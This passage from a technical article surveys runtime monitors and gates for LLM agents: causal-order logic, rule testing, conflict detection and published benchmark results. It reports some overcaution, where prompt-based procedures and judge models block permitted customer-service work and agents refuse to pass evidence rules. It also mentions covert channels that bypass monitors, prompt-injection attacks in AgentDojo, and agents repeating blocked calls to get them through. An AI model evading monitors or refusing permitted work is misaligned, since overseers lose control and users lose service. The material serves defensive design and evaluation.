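When a message arrives, the monitor compares the message's clock with the receiver's, agent by agent. Where the message has the higher counter, its rows replace the receiver's. Otherwise the receiver keeps its own, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer rows. The monitor then counts the new event and evaluates all the formulas again, using the stored values from one step earlier for S and Y, as a monitor with a single log does.

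Information can therefore reach an agent indirectly. For example, the TestRunner may report a failure only to the Orchestrator, which then sends the Committer a merge proposal. The tables attached to the proposal contain the failure even if the text doesn't mention it, so the guard becomes false.

The method builds on *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). The logic in that paper assumes that every process knows the others' starting values, whereas Bollig treats an agent that nobody has heard from as unknown. He also uses the formulas to choose the next step of a workflow.

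Bollig proves that, for every event in every possible run, the value an agent's monitor has computed for a formula immediately after processing the event is true if and only if the formula holds there by the logic's definition. Someone who could see the whole run but judged the agent only by its causal past would get the same answer. The proof assumes that the tables senders attach arrive unchanged. Bollig checked it with the proof assistant Lean 4, but for an abstract version of the monitor, so a bug in the Python program could still produce a wrong answer.

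On an Intel Core i9 processor, the code-review guard took 0.047 ms for an ordinary event, 0.069 ms for sending and 0.072 ms for receiving. The scaling tests used artificial guards made up of many comparisons.

| Test | Agents | Comparisons | Variables | Time to receive | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | – | 1 | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
| More agents | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
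| More agents | 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| Longer guard | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 ms | 1.9 KB |
| Longer guard | 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| More variables | 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.448 ms | 27.3 KB |
| More variables | 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

The times exclude encoding and sending the data. Even so, a few milliseconds hardly matter when a model takes seconds to write a reply. Message size will probably become a problem first, since it grows with the number of agents multiplied by the length of the guards. Leaving out agents that no guard mentions would reduce it.

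### Programs that know which messages to expect

CPL extends ZipperGen, a framework that Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) introduced in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A programmer writes one workflow for all the agents, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each. At each branch or loop, one agent decides, and ZipperGen adds control messages that tell the others that agent's decision.

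In one workflow, a Planner may send a plan to a human reviewer before an Executor carries it out. The reviewer's comments and the Executor's result both go to an Orchestrator, and the result may arrive first. If the Orchestrator processed messages in the order they arrived, it could get stuck. The Planner therefore notifies it in a control message that a review is under way, and the Orchestrator processes the comments before the result.

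The derived programs can't deadlock, meaning the agents never all wait for messages that nobody will send. This holds even if a language model writes the workflow during the run, as long as the workflow is well formed. The models can still give wrong answers, and the job can still fail.

The workflow above also shows why the exact causal order matters. The review goes to the Orchestrator, not the Executor, so the Executor may carry out the plan before the human has read it. Bollig and colleagues designed it that way, but an approval step would require the Executor to wait for a message from the reviewer. ZipperGen would then preserve that order in the separate programs.

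### A failed test whose news is still on its way

Suppose the tests pass, the Committer receives the result, and the Orchestrator proposes a merge. Meanwhile, another test has failed, but the TestRunner's message about it hasn't arrived. The latest test result the Committer has received is still the pass, so the guard is true and the Committer merges a faulty patch.

Allowing the merge is correct under CPL's definitions, and Bollig presents it as the intended behaviour. A monitor that read a single log sorted by sending time would block the merge, but no agent has such a log at the moment of decision. It would also be unfair to blame the Committer. The people affected still have a faulty patch, but they can make such cases rarer in several ways.

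The Committer could ask the TestRunner again just before merging. The reply carries the TestRunner's current tables, so it includes the failure even if the original message about it has not arrived. The Committer can still miss a test that fails after the TestRunner replies.

Waiting for acknowledgements from all participants is the more thorough option. Lamport gives an algorithm of this kind for a resource that only one process may use at a time:

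1. A process sends a numbered request to all the others.
2. Each of them puts the request in its own queue and acknowledges it.
3. The process goes ahead once its request is first in its own queue and it has received a message with a later number from everyone else.
4. When it has finished, it tells the others, and they delete the request.

This would let the shop and the warehouse enforce the ban on order 17 without a common gate, provided the last message also includes what the agent did. But if one participant stops, none of the others can proceed. Lamport adds that without physical time there is no way to distinguish a failed process from a paused one.

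Finally, all results and merge requests could go through one orchestrator, but it too may receive the news of the failure late.

| Method | Delay before the merge | If a participant stops | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the latest known results | none | its last result stays in force | a failure whose news is on its way |
| Ask the tester again | one round trip to the tester | merges wait only if the tester has stopped | a failure after the tester's reply |
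| Wait for everyone's acknowledgement | one round trip to the slowest participant | every merge waits, whoever has stopped | a failure after the tester's acknowledgement |
| Route everything through one orchestrator | one round trip to the orchestrator | every merge waits if the orchestrator has stopped | a failure whose news hasn't reached the orchestrator |

The orchestrator can check the order of refunds and replacements more reliably than the order of tests. A refund can't start until the gate permits it, so the gate's order is the real order, and reservations cover the time until the payment finishes. A test failure happens on the tester's machine whether or not anyone has recorded it, and the orchestrator learns of it only afterwards.

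Messages can also reach the orchestrator in a misleading order, as Lamport points out for a central scheduler. The approval agent might send its approval to the gate and then tell the refund agent to go ahead. If the refund request arrives before the approval, the gate will refuse a refund that was approved. The request should include the approval's number, so that the gate can wait briefly for that approval if it hasn't arrived.

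For order 17, it is best to keep one gate and have the warehouse's agent ask it for permission before each dispatch. If the connection fails, dispatches are delayed, but that is better than sending kettles to customers who have already been refunded. The Committer can rely on the tester's latest known results for a patch that is easy to revert, but it should ask the tester again before a release that can't be undone.

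### Earlier monitors for agents' conversations

A *trace expression*, a notation from the earlier work on multi-agent systems, describes the acceptable sequences of events directly. It is built from single events using operators for sequence (·), choice (∨), satisfying both requirements (∧), and interleaving in any way (|). The monitor rewrites the expression after each event, as it would an LTL formula, and reports a violation if the expression doesn't allow the event.

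An expression can also refer to itself, which lets it describe nesting to any depth. Suppose agents may delegate work to others, who may delegate parts of it further, and every delegation has to end before the one that contains it. With ε for the empty sequence, that is

T = ε ∨ (*delegate* · T · *return* · T)

No LTL formula and no finite automaton can express this for unlimited depth, because the monitor has to remember how many delegations are open.

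*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) uses a language based on trace expressions to monitor agents built with JaCaMo, a framework for programming multi-agent systems. A component called the sniffer picks up every message between the agents and passes it to one central monitor. If a message breaks a rule, a special agent can warn the agents concerned, which then have to recover by themselves.

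Their example is a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. Under one rule, a user who has asked for a check of a proposed allocation and received the result must respond to it, for instance by accepting or declining the allocation, before changing the subject. Another requires an answer after every question:

{let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*

The variables take their values from the question, so one rule covers every pair of agents, but it works for only one conversation at a time because the next message after a question has to be its answer. If the refund agent asks the approval agent something and the replacement agent then asks the orchestrator something else, the monitor reports a violation although nobody has done anything wrong. The shop would need a separate monitor for each pair of agents, or the interleaving operator. The sniffer also records messages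 in a single order, which is only one of the possible orders if the agents run on different machines. The paper demonstrates the two rules but doesn't measure how quickly or reliably the system detects violations.

A central monitor like this is simple, but it can become a bottleneck. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) presents an algorithm in which local monitors exchange messages to detect violations of any rule that a finite automaton can express. An algorithm in Kazemlou's master's thesis (2017) tolerates f crashes if the monitors communicate in f + 1 synchronised rounds, so two rounds are enough for one crash. In another of the thesis's algorithms, the monitors don't communicate. Each reports the set of verdicts that fit what it has observed, and the verdicts common to all the sets are those that a central monitor would give. If one monitor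 reports "kept or broken" and another "broken or undecided", the rule is broken. Someone still has to collect the sets, so this suits auditing actions afterwards better than blocking them in advance.

### When events are missing

A log can also have gaps if a message is lost or a machine stops recording. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) handles gaps by adding probabilities to trace expressions. In one example, the first message is missing, and the protocol allows message 1 with probability 0.7 or message 4 with probability 0.3. The monitor keeps track of both possibilities. After message 1, either message 2 (0.6) or message 3 (0.4) may follow.

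If the monitor then observes message 2, only message 1 fits the protocol as the missing event. The result can be stated as the probability of having reached this point in the protocol, which remains 0.7 because the observed message counts as certain, or as the probability of the whole sequence, which is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Neither figure is 1, because the missing event may have been message 4, in which case message 2 was a violation.

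The shop needs this caution because, when a refund follows a gap in its log, only a missing approval could make the refund acceptable. A monitor that filled the gap by assuming that the agents follow the rules would treat every such refund as approved, even if nobody had approved it. At the gate, an approval missing from the log should count as no approval. Probabilities are more useful in an audit, where they can help staff decide which incomplete logs to look at first.

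The method requires one gap for each missing event, so it works only if the number of missing events is known. Vector clocks could provide that number. For example, if an auditor has five of the approval agent's events and the vector clock on a later message shows the agent's counter at seven, two events are missing.

Ten gaps with two options each give 1,024 possible combinations. Ancona and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several monitors that are each responsible for part of the system and can compare observations. The researchers have written a prototype but leave tests in real settings to future work.

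### What changes with language models

Causal order and vector clocks don't depend on how an agent chooses its actions, so they work unmodified for language models. The software around the model handles the clocks and tables, which needn't appear in the text the model reads.

That software should also evaluate the guards. An agent's causal past contains every message that has reached it, but the model may no longer have them all in its context, especially in a long run where the software has to shorten the text. A Committer that received a failed test result an hour ago may still propose a merge. The guard will block the merge even where an instruction in the prompt might not.

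The protocols in older systems are harder to apply to agents built on language models. The monitor in *RV4JaCa* recognises a question by a field in the message, but language-model agents often write free text, in which one paragraph may answer one question, ask another and withdraw an earlier statement. The shop would have to give its agents fixed message types or use a second model to label the text, which would introduce errors. Probabilities learned from past runs are also less stable, because a new version of the model may behave differently under the same protocol.

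Agents with general tools can also communicate in many ways outside the monitored channels. Ferrando and colleagues call these covert channels and point out that agents may be unable to follow some protocols without them. However, if the TestRunner writes "version 2 fails" in a shared file and the Committer reads it, their vector clocks don't show that information passed between them. To fix this, the software treats the file like a message. It stores the writer's clock and tables with the file and merges them into those of any agent that opens it.

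## Testing the rules, and what published tests have found

A monitor can follow its formula exactly and still block the wrong calls, because the formula may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule engine for agents' tool calls, notes that its rules always give the same call the same verdict, but that this doesn't guarantee the verdict is correct. The shop should therefore test its rules before the gate enforces them. It can start with recorded orders, where a mistake does no harm, and leave live orders until last.

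### Replaying recorded runs

Suppose the shop has kept the traces of 5,000 orders that closed before it had a gate. Staff run the monitors over these traces and read every alert. Some alerts will reflect real violations, and others will come from a fault in the record or the rule. For example, if a manager used to approve some refunds by phone, the monitor will report those refunds as unapproved. The shop then has to decide whether to forbid phone approvals or start recording them.

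The gate and the replay should use the same code, or the replay will test a different monitor from the one that later blocks calls. The ContrAgent system uses one checker per rule for both jobs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, the paper that describes it, proves that for safety properties, the replay finds a violation if and only if a live monitor would have found one at some step, provided the rule's assumption holds for the whole run.

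A replay is accurate only up to the first block. After that, the agent would have received a refusal instead of a confirmation, and nobody knows what it would have done next. The replay can count the orders that the gate would have interrupted, but not the customers whose problems would still have been solved. It also can't test a rule against violations that don't appear in the sample. If no customer in the sample received both a refund and a replacement, a monitor without the rule against this would perform as well as one with it.

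The shop should keep these traces, along with the staff's judgement of each alert, and replay them whenever someone changes a rule. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system that partly automates this. A language model proposes changes to the rules, then ordinary code checks each change and replays earlier runs. The system weighs the failures a change fixes against the behaviour the old rules already handled correctly.

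### Planting violations

The shop can test rules that nobody has broken yet by starting with the trace *approve*(17), *refund*(17), *notify*(17), which should pass every rule, and making one change at a time.

| Change to the trace | Rule that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the approval | a refund needs an approval |
| Change the order number in the approval to 12 | the approval must be for the same order |
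| Insert a revocation before the refund | the approval still stands |
| Repeat the refund | each approval covers one refund |
| Insert a replacement before the refund | never both |
| Insert a replacement after the refund | never both |
| Move the notice to 25 hours after the refund | notify within 24 hours |

The ban needs both rows because the shop wrote it as two formulas, and someone may have forgotten one.

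*ToolGuardian* recommends rule-coverage tests, mutation tests, scenarios written by independent authors and, for the critical parts of a policy, formal safety invariants. A coverage test confirms that the test set exercises every rule, ideally with at least one call that the rule permits and one that it refuses. In a mutation test, the staff damage the rule instead of the trace, for example by deleting a Y or swapping the two sides of an S. If every test still passes, the test set can't distinguish the damaged rule from the correct one and needs more cases. Independent authors help because someone who misunderstands the policy will probably make the same mistake in both the rule and its tests.

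The shop can test a small rule on every short trace. If exactly one of five propositions is true at each event, there are 780 traces of one to four events (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). A program can run the gate's code and a separately written check on all of them in well under a second, and a person needs to read only the traces on which the two disagree. Traces of up to four events are enough to expose a missing Y or a revocation that blocks refunds forever. To expose mistakes about order numbers, agents or time limits, the traces must include those details.

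### Rules that can never fail

The same-instant reading of the ban, G ¬(*refund* ∧ *replace*), can never fail a replay because each event records only one action. A solver can find such rules before anyone runs them. The shop gives it the one-action constraint and asks for a trace that breaks the rule. If none exists, the rule forbids nothing. A contract has the same fault if its assumption can never hold, since the agent then keeps the contract whatever it does. ContrAgent tests each contract for this when it loads the rules.

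Other rules can fail in principle but pass because the runs never test them. Elkoussy and Perez found this in their own experiment, which asked models where a function or class was defined in a codebase. The rule required every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or to refuse. With this prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and supported by the tools' output. Most of the other answers that passed were refusals, which satisfied the rule because they contained no file paths, identifiers or numbers to check.

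The shop can detect this by counting the runs in which each rule's trigger occurred. If agents withdrew an approval in 12 of the 5,000 old orders, the replay tested the rule about withdrawn approvals on only those 12.

### Rules that conflict

Customers complain that they hear nothing after the shop approves their refunds, so a manager adds a rule that the next action after an approval must be a notice. The shop now has the following three rules, where X means the next action on the same order.

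| Name | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice | G(*approve* → X *notify*) | the action right after an approval is a notice |
| True notice | G(*notify* → O *refund*) | no notice before a refund |
| Approved refund | G(*refund* → O *approve*) | no refund before an approval |

An order on which no agent acts satisfies all three rules, but no run with a refund does. A refund needs an earlier approval, so such a run would have a first approval. A notice must follow that approval immediately, and the notice needs an earlier refund. Since nothing happens between the approval and the notice, that refund must have come before the first approval. But then the refund has no earlier approval, which breaks the rule that it needs one.

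If the gate checks the rules separately, it finds nothing wrong at first. When the approval agent proposes its approval, each rule taken alone can still be kept, so the gate permits the call. Then it refuses whatever comes next:

| Next proposal for order 17 | Rule that refuses it |
|---|---|
| *notify* | true notice |
| *refund* | prompt notice |
| *replace* | prompt notice |
| close the case | prompt notice |

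The refund agent is told to send the notice before making the refund. When it tries to send the notice, it is told to make the refund first, so it has no acceptable call left.

To find conflicts, ContrAgent uses a solver to check whether all the rules in a library can apply and hold together. It also gives the solver the relations between numerical conditions, for example that a count of at most 5 excludes a count above 7. If no trace satisfies all these constraints, it lists every *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of rules that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were removed. This check would miss the shop's conflict, because an order on which nothing happens satisfies all three formulas.

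The shop therefore has to add what it wants to be possible, in this case F *refund*. With that condition, the solver finds that no trace works, and the core contains F *refund* and all three rules. Dropping any rule would make a refund possible:

- without prompt notice: *approve*, *refund*, *notify*;
- without true notice: *approve*, *notify*, *refund*;
- without approved refund: *refund* alone.

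The solver can't determine which rule the manager should change. Here, the manager wanted customers to hear about the approval, but the shop's only template is for confirming that the money has been paid. Adding a second template for approvals, with its own proposition, would remove the conflict. The shop should repeat the test for each outcome it needs, including a replacement, a rejected complaint, and a refund after someone has withdrawn an approval and granted it again.

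A gate can also avoid such dead ends during the run. *MENTOR* describes a system that permits a call only if a complete, acceptable run is still possible afterwards. The system combines the temporal rules in one graph, which represents a game where the agent chooses the calls and its environment chooses their results. Before the agent starts, the system marks the calls at each point that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing, so it can suggest one after a refusal. With the shop's three rules, such a gate would already refuse the approval. The agent wouldn't get stuck halfway, but the customer still wouldn't get her money, so someone has to find and resolve the conflict.

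### Running without blocking

For the last test, the gate checks every live call and records its verdict, but lets the call through. The shop's older checks stay in force, and staff read the new verdicts each day. Unlike a replay, this test covers the shop's current models, real delays, lost connections and overlapping actions.

Staff should count only the first refusal on each order, because if the gate had blocked a replacement, the situation behind any later alert about it would not have arisen. The test also doesn't show how agents react to a refusal, so the shop should turn on blocking for one rule at a time. Perhaps it should start with the ban, which relies on confirmed events and prevents an expensive mistake.

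### How many blocks are right

Let p be the share of runs that break a rule, d the share of those that the gate blocks, and f the share of acceptable runs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocks that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose d is 95% and f is 0.8%. The result then depends mostly on how often agents break the rules.

| Runs that break a rule | Right blocks in 100,000 runs | False blocks in 100,000 runs | Share of blocks that are right |
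|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 720 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 792 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 799 | 11% |

Many benchmarks resemble the top row, because researchers fill them with attacks and forbidden requests. An organization whose agents usually follow the rules is closer to the bottom row, where about eight of every nine blocks by the same gate are mistaken. Better detection hardly helps, since even if the gate caught all 100 violations, only 11% of its blocks would be correct. Reducing false blocks from 0.8% to 0.01% would raise the share of correct blocks to about 90%.

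A gate can still be worthwhile when only 11% of its blocks are correct. If each false block takes two minutes of staff time, 799 of them take about 27 hours, while preventing 95 double payments of €60 saves €5,700. The greater danger is that staff will start releasing blocked calls without reading them.

Error rates per call also add up over a run. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.1% of calls, and its mistakes are independent, it interrupts about 2% of acceptable 20-call runs.

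Small tests can't establish rates this low. Suppose the gate makes no false blocks in 123 acceptable runs, the number of harmless runs in Kekatos and colleagues' AgentDojo replay. If the true rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)¹²³. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 2.4%, so the test can't rule out rates below about 2.4% with the usual 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. The shop would need about 375 runs without a false block to support a rate below 0.8%, and about 30,000 to support one below 0.01%. The old orders can help supply these runs, provided that they resemble the new ones.

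### Rules drafted by language models

Writing formulas takes time and some training, so people increasingly have language models draft them. Syntax errors are a minor problem because a parser rejects them, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning goes straight into the monitor. Dantas and colleagues found in their survey that LTL drafts were syntactically correct more than 90% of the time but had the right meaning in only 44.4% to 86.11% of cases, depending on how the researchers handled ambiguous wording.

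The older results are near the bottom of that range. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote correct formulas for 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case it translated "unless" as a simple negation, although the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models on 15 requirements from real specification documents. Given two worked examples, each model wrote five formulas for each requirement, and the researchers judged all 450 by hand.

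| Model | Right at the first attempt | At least one of five attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

With 75 formulas per model, the top two models were one formula apart. The differences between requirements were much larger. Every model always succeeded on one requirement that the researchers had rated hard, in which a system repeats a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs. The researchers think this is probably because the structure fits LTL's "until" operator well. The models did worst on two short requirements about exceptions and exclusive permissions.

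One of these allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the drafts were right. A typical draft required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did, so a system that allowed the override then would still satisfy the formula. Four of the six models never got this requirement right in five attempts. Under the other requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Here 27% of the drafts were right, and the rest often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

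The shop's ban has a similar form. From "refunds are allowed except after a replacement", a model might write G(¬O *replace* → *refund_allowed*), which holds in every run where the agents send a replacement kettle and then refund the customer. The correct formula is G(O *replace* → ¬*refund*). Replaying acceptable orders wouldn't expose the mistake, but adding one order that breaks the ban would.

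Agreement between drafts also does not show that they are right. GPT 5.2 had the best results but repeated the same formula least often, partly because it wrote the same requirement correctly in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more consistent but made more mistakes.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) provides a comparison using rules that don't involve the order of events. Given each policy and one fixed prompt, Claude wrote access rules that passed all automatic tests for 15.3% of 372 policies. The share rose to 50.3% with a procedure that broke the task into steps and checked the results, mostly because of policies for which the simple prompt had produced nothing usable. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a rule matches the policy's intent.

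Several systems limit what the model can get wrong. In *VIGIL*, the model may use only names that appear in its inputs, and it must mark a requirement as unsupported if it can't express the requirement with those names. Ordinary code then rejects invalid statements. ContrAgent's model fills in templates, and the system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The reviewer would probably catch a missing exception only by comparing the translation with the original policy, since the translation of a wrong formula can sound sensible.

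*MENTOR* uses one language model, the translator, to draft rules from a manual, and another, the evaluator, to write test traces from the same manual and label each one acceptable or not. Ordinary code compares the labels with the rules' verdicts. The translator can then revise a rule or contest a label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. *MENTOR* treats agreement as evidence that a rule is correct, not as proof. If both models misread a sentence in the manual in the same way, the rule and the test will agree even though both are wrong.

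*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a checking program and a machine-checked Lean proof that the program fits the specification. Even with this proof, a person has to confirm that the specification matches the policy and that no rules conflict.

The newest model in these studies is GPT-6 Astra. Bollig had it write workflows with guards in his Causal Past Logic, using Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, at low reasoning effort. Each workflow had four agents, L0 to L3, which passed a message along in that order. The model attempted each of two tasks three times.

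In the easier task, L3 had to report the result of a coin toss stored at L0, although the messages themselves contained only a meaningless token. All three attempts were correct. In the other task, L0 recorded three test results or status changes before the message set off. A pass remained valid while further checks ran, a failure cancelled it, and a later pass restored it. L3 therefore needed the guard

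@L0(*status* ≠ failed S *status* = passed)

The guide the model read contained no temporal operator, so in two attempts it looked up "since" in the software's documentation. In the remaining attempt it guessed the name, got the capitalization wrong and corrected it after an error message. It then put the operator, S, outside @L0(…), so the guard checked the history of L3 instead of L0. Tests the model had written for its workflow exposed the mistake, and the model moved the operator.

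All three final guards gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three updates. This is encouraging, but the study included only six attempts, and its tasks left out the harder part of Bollig's code-review example, in which a pass for an old version of the patch must not count for a new one. The misplaced operator was valid syntax, so without the tests it would probably have stayed in the workflow.

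### What the published tests cover

Most tests of temporal rules on language-model agents, including those of Agent-C described earlier, use one agent at a time. An exception is *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025), which tests three agents that hand a conversation to each other. The table below lists the main tests.

| Test | Agents in a run | Live or replay | Models |
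|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent on SOPBench | one | live | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| ContrAgent on SOPBench records | one | replay | 23 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| ContrAgent on AgentDojo | one | replay | 22 models |
| ContrAgent on τ²-bench | one | replay | Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini |
| Elkoussy and Perez | one | live | seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 |
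| *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* | three | live, without blocking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 |

### ContrAgent

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sponsio Labs published the ContrAgent results in September 2026. Sponsio Labs develops the open-source software that ContrAgent builds on, so it has an interest in good results.

SOPBench tests whether an agent follows written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. Its tasks include requests that the procedure permits and requests that it forbids. The researchers ran 40 tasks per area with Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged the results over three trials.

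| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model prevented as much harm, or nearly as much, but they also stopped a lot of legitimate work, and this got worse as the procedure got longer. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. But on tasks with one or two constraints, ContrAgent's agent completed 78%, compared with 93% for the agent without rules, a loss that doesn't show in the average.

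With the weaker Flash-Lite, the prompt's correct blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's rate stayed at 98% because its verdicts don't depend on the model behind the agent, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks. A stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash might follow a prompt better, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller today.

The researchers built the rules from the benchmark's own formal description of each procedure, so the test is a good measure of how well correct rules are enforced, but not of how well rules can be written from ordinary text.

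Results were less favourable when the same rules were tested on a replay of older SOPBench runs. The monitor wrongly blocked less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models, and at most 4.5% for the others, but it caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Giving it perfect information about whether the critical action had succeeded raised the share caught by just 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from requirements that the rules didn't cover, not from errors in interpreting the record.

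In the replay, the monitor caught 54.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 unsafe runs, the lowest share of any model. If the agent avoided 32% of forbidden actions by itself and the monitor caught 54.7% of the rest, the total would be about 69%, but the live result was 98%. The recorded violations probably differed in kind from those in the live test.

In the AgentDojo replay, ContrAgent's rule blocks an action with outside effects if the action's target, such as a recipient, comes from a tool's output and isn't among the task's legitimate targets. In recorded runs from 22 models, the rule would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and would have wrongly blocked actions in 0.8% of harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that would still have succeeded involved no malicious tool call.

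These figures have two weaknesses. The replay counts an attack as stopped after the first block, although a live agent might have tried another route. The researchers also took some of the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which the shop doesn't have when a customer writes in. A second version of the rules reduced successful attacks to 1.7%, but the researchers derived it from the same attacks they tested it on and present it only as a diagnostic.

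In a third replay, the monitor classified 571 records from R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. It flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. More than half of the records in the benchmark are unsafe, so these figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 3% of the safe ones. If only one record in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the records it flagged would be unsafe.

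τ²-bench scores a customer-service agent by the final state of a database. ContrAgent checked 4,464 recorded runs against 37 rules from the written policies. Agents attempted each task four times, and a task counted as a success only if all four attempts succeeded. Judged by the final state alone, Claude 3.7 succeeded on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When all four attempts also had to follow the rules, it scored 0% in all three areas.

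Nearly all of this gap comes from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs with a correct outcome. Without that rule, the picture changes:

| Area | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and no violation, apart from the same-turn rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 19% |

Some of the other violations matter more. In telecom, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. A single compliance score gives this the same weight as a breach of the same-turn rule. The shop should report results for each rule separately, so that a harmless violation in every run doesn't hide the rare double payment.

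### How agents respond to a refusal

Elkoussy and Perez tested how models behave when a monitor intervenes. Their language, AgentLTL, scores a run by adding up the weights of the constraints it violated:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated constraints / weight of all constraints)

Each agent worked alone on artificial tasks that required up to 50 tool calls in a set order. The tools had names like tool_a and did simple arithmetic, so the models couldn't answer from general knowledge. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the monitor only scored the finished run. In the second, "block and warn", the monitor refused a call that broke a constraint but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. In the third, "soft block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

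| Model | Score only | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

A warning improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run gave the lowest score for three (the paper's text gives four), because a stopped agent can't make up for its mistake. These results support the shop's choice to refuse a call and explain why before involving a person. But the shop can't copy "block and warn", which would let the refund agent pay after a second attempt.

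As in τ²-bench, correct results didn't imply correct procedure. With scoring only, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied just 15% of the constraints on the overall sequence of calls. Elkoussy and Perez note that their arithmetic tools never fail or return unclear results, so the interventions might have different effects in a real workplace.

They also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. Using rules for training makes testing them more important, because the model will learn a mistaken rule along with the others.

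### A live test with three agents

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* uses a demonstration program from Google's Agent Development Kit. A weather agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. A monitor called Oroboro reads every tool call, including the calls that transfer control, and checks three rules:

- After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call says hello and the one after that returns control to the weather agent.
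- After a transfer to the farewell agent, the next call says goodbye and the one after that returns control.
- After control returns to the weather agent, its next call fetches the weather or transfers control again.

The test used two scripted messages, one asking for a greeting and the weather, the other for the weather in New York. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind all three agents produced no violations. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 ran the greeting and farewell agents, the monitor raised an alarm in three of ten runs. In the published example, the greeting agent said hello, then transferred control to itself. It told the user it had no access to weather data, and the conversation recovered only after the next message. The monitor reported the wrong transfer immediately, without reading any of the text.

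Ten runs are too few to show that the larger model was more reliable. If both set-ups were equally prone to errors, all three faulty runs would fall in the Llama group about one time in ten. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The script contains no farewell, so nothing in it should have triggered the farewell rule, and the rule could pass every run without being tested.

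The three agents took turns, so the experiment didn't include overlapping actions. A closer test for the shop would repeatedly send the refund and replacement agents the same complaint at the same moment and count how often both actions get through.

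## What a monitored run does not show

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has her €60 back. The gate blocked the replacement, the notice went out on time, and the monitor reports no violation. This result means that the run's recorded events broke none of the written rules.

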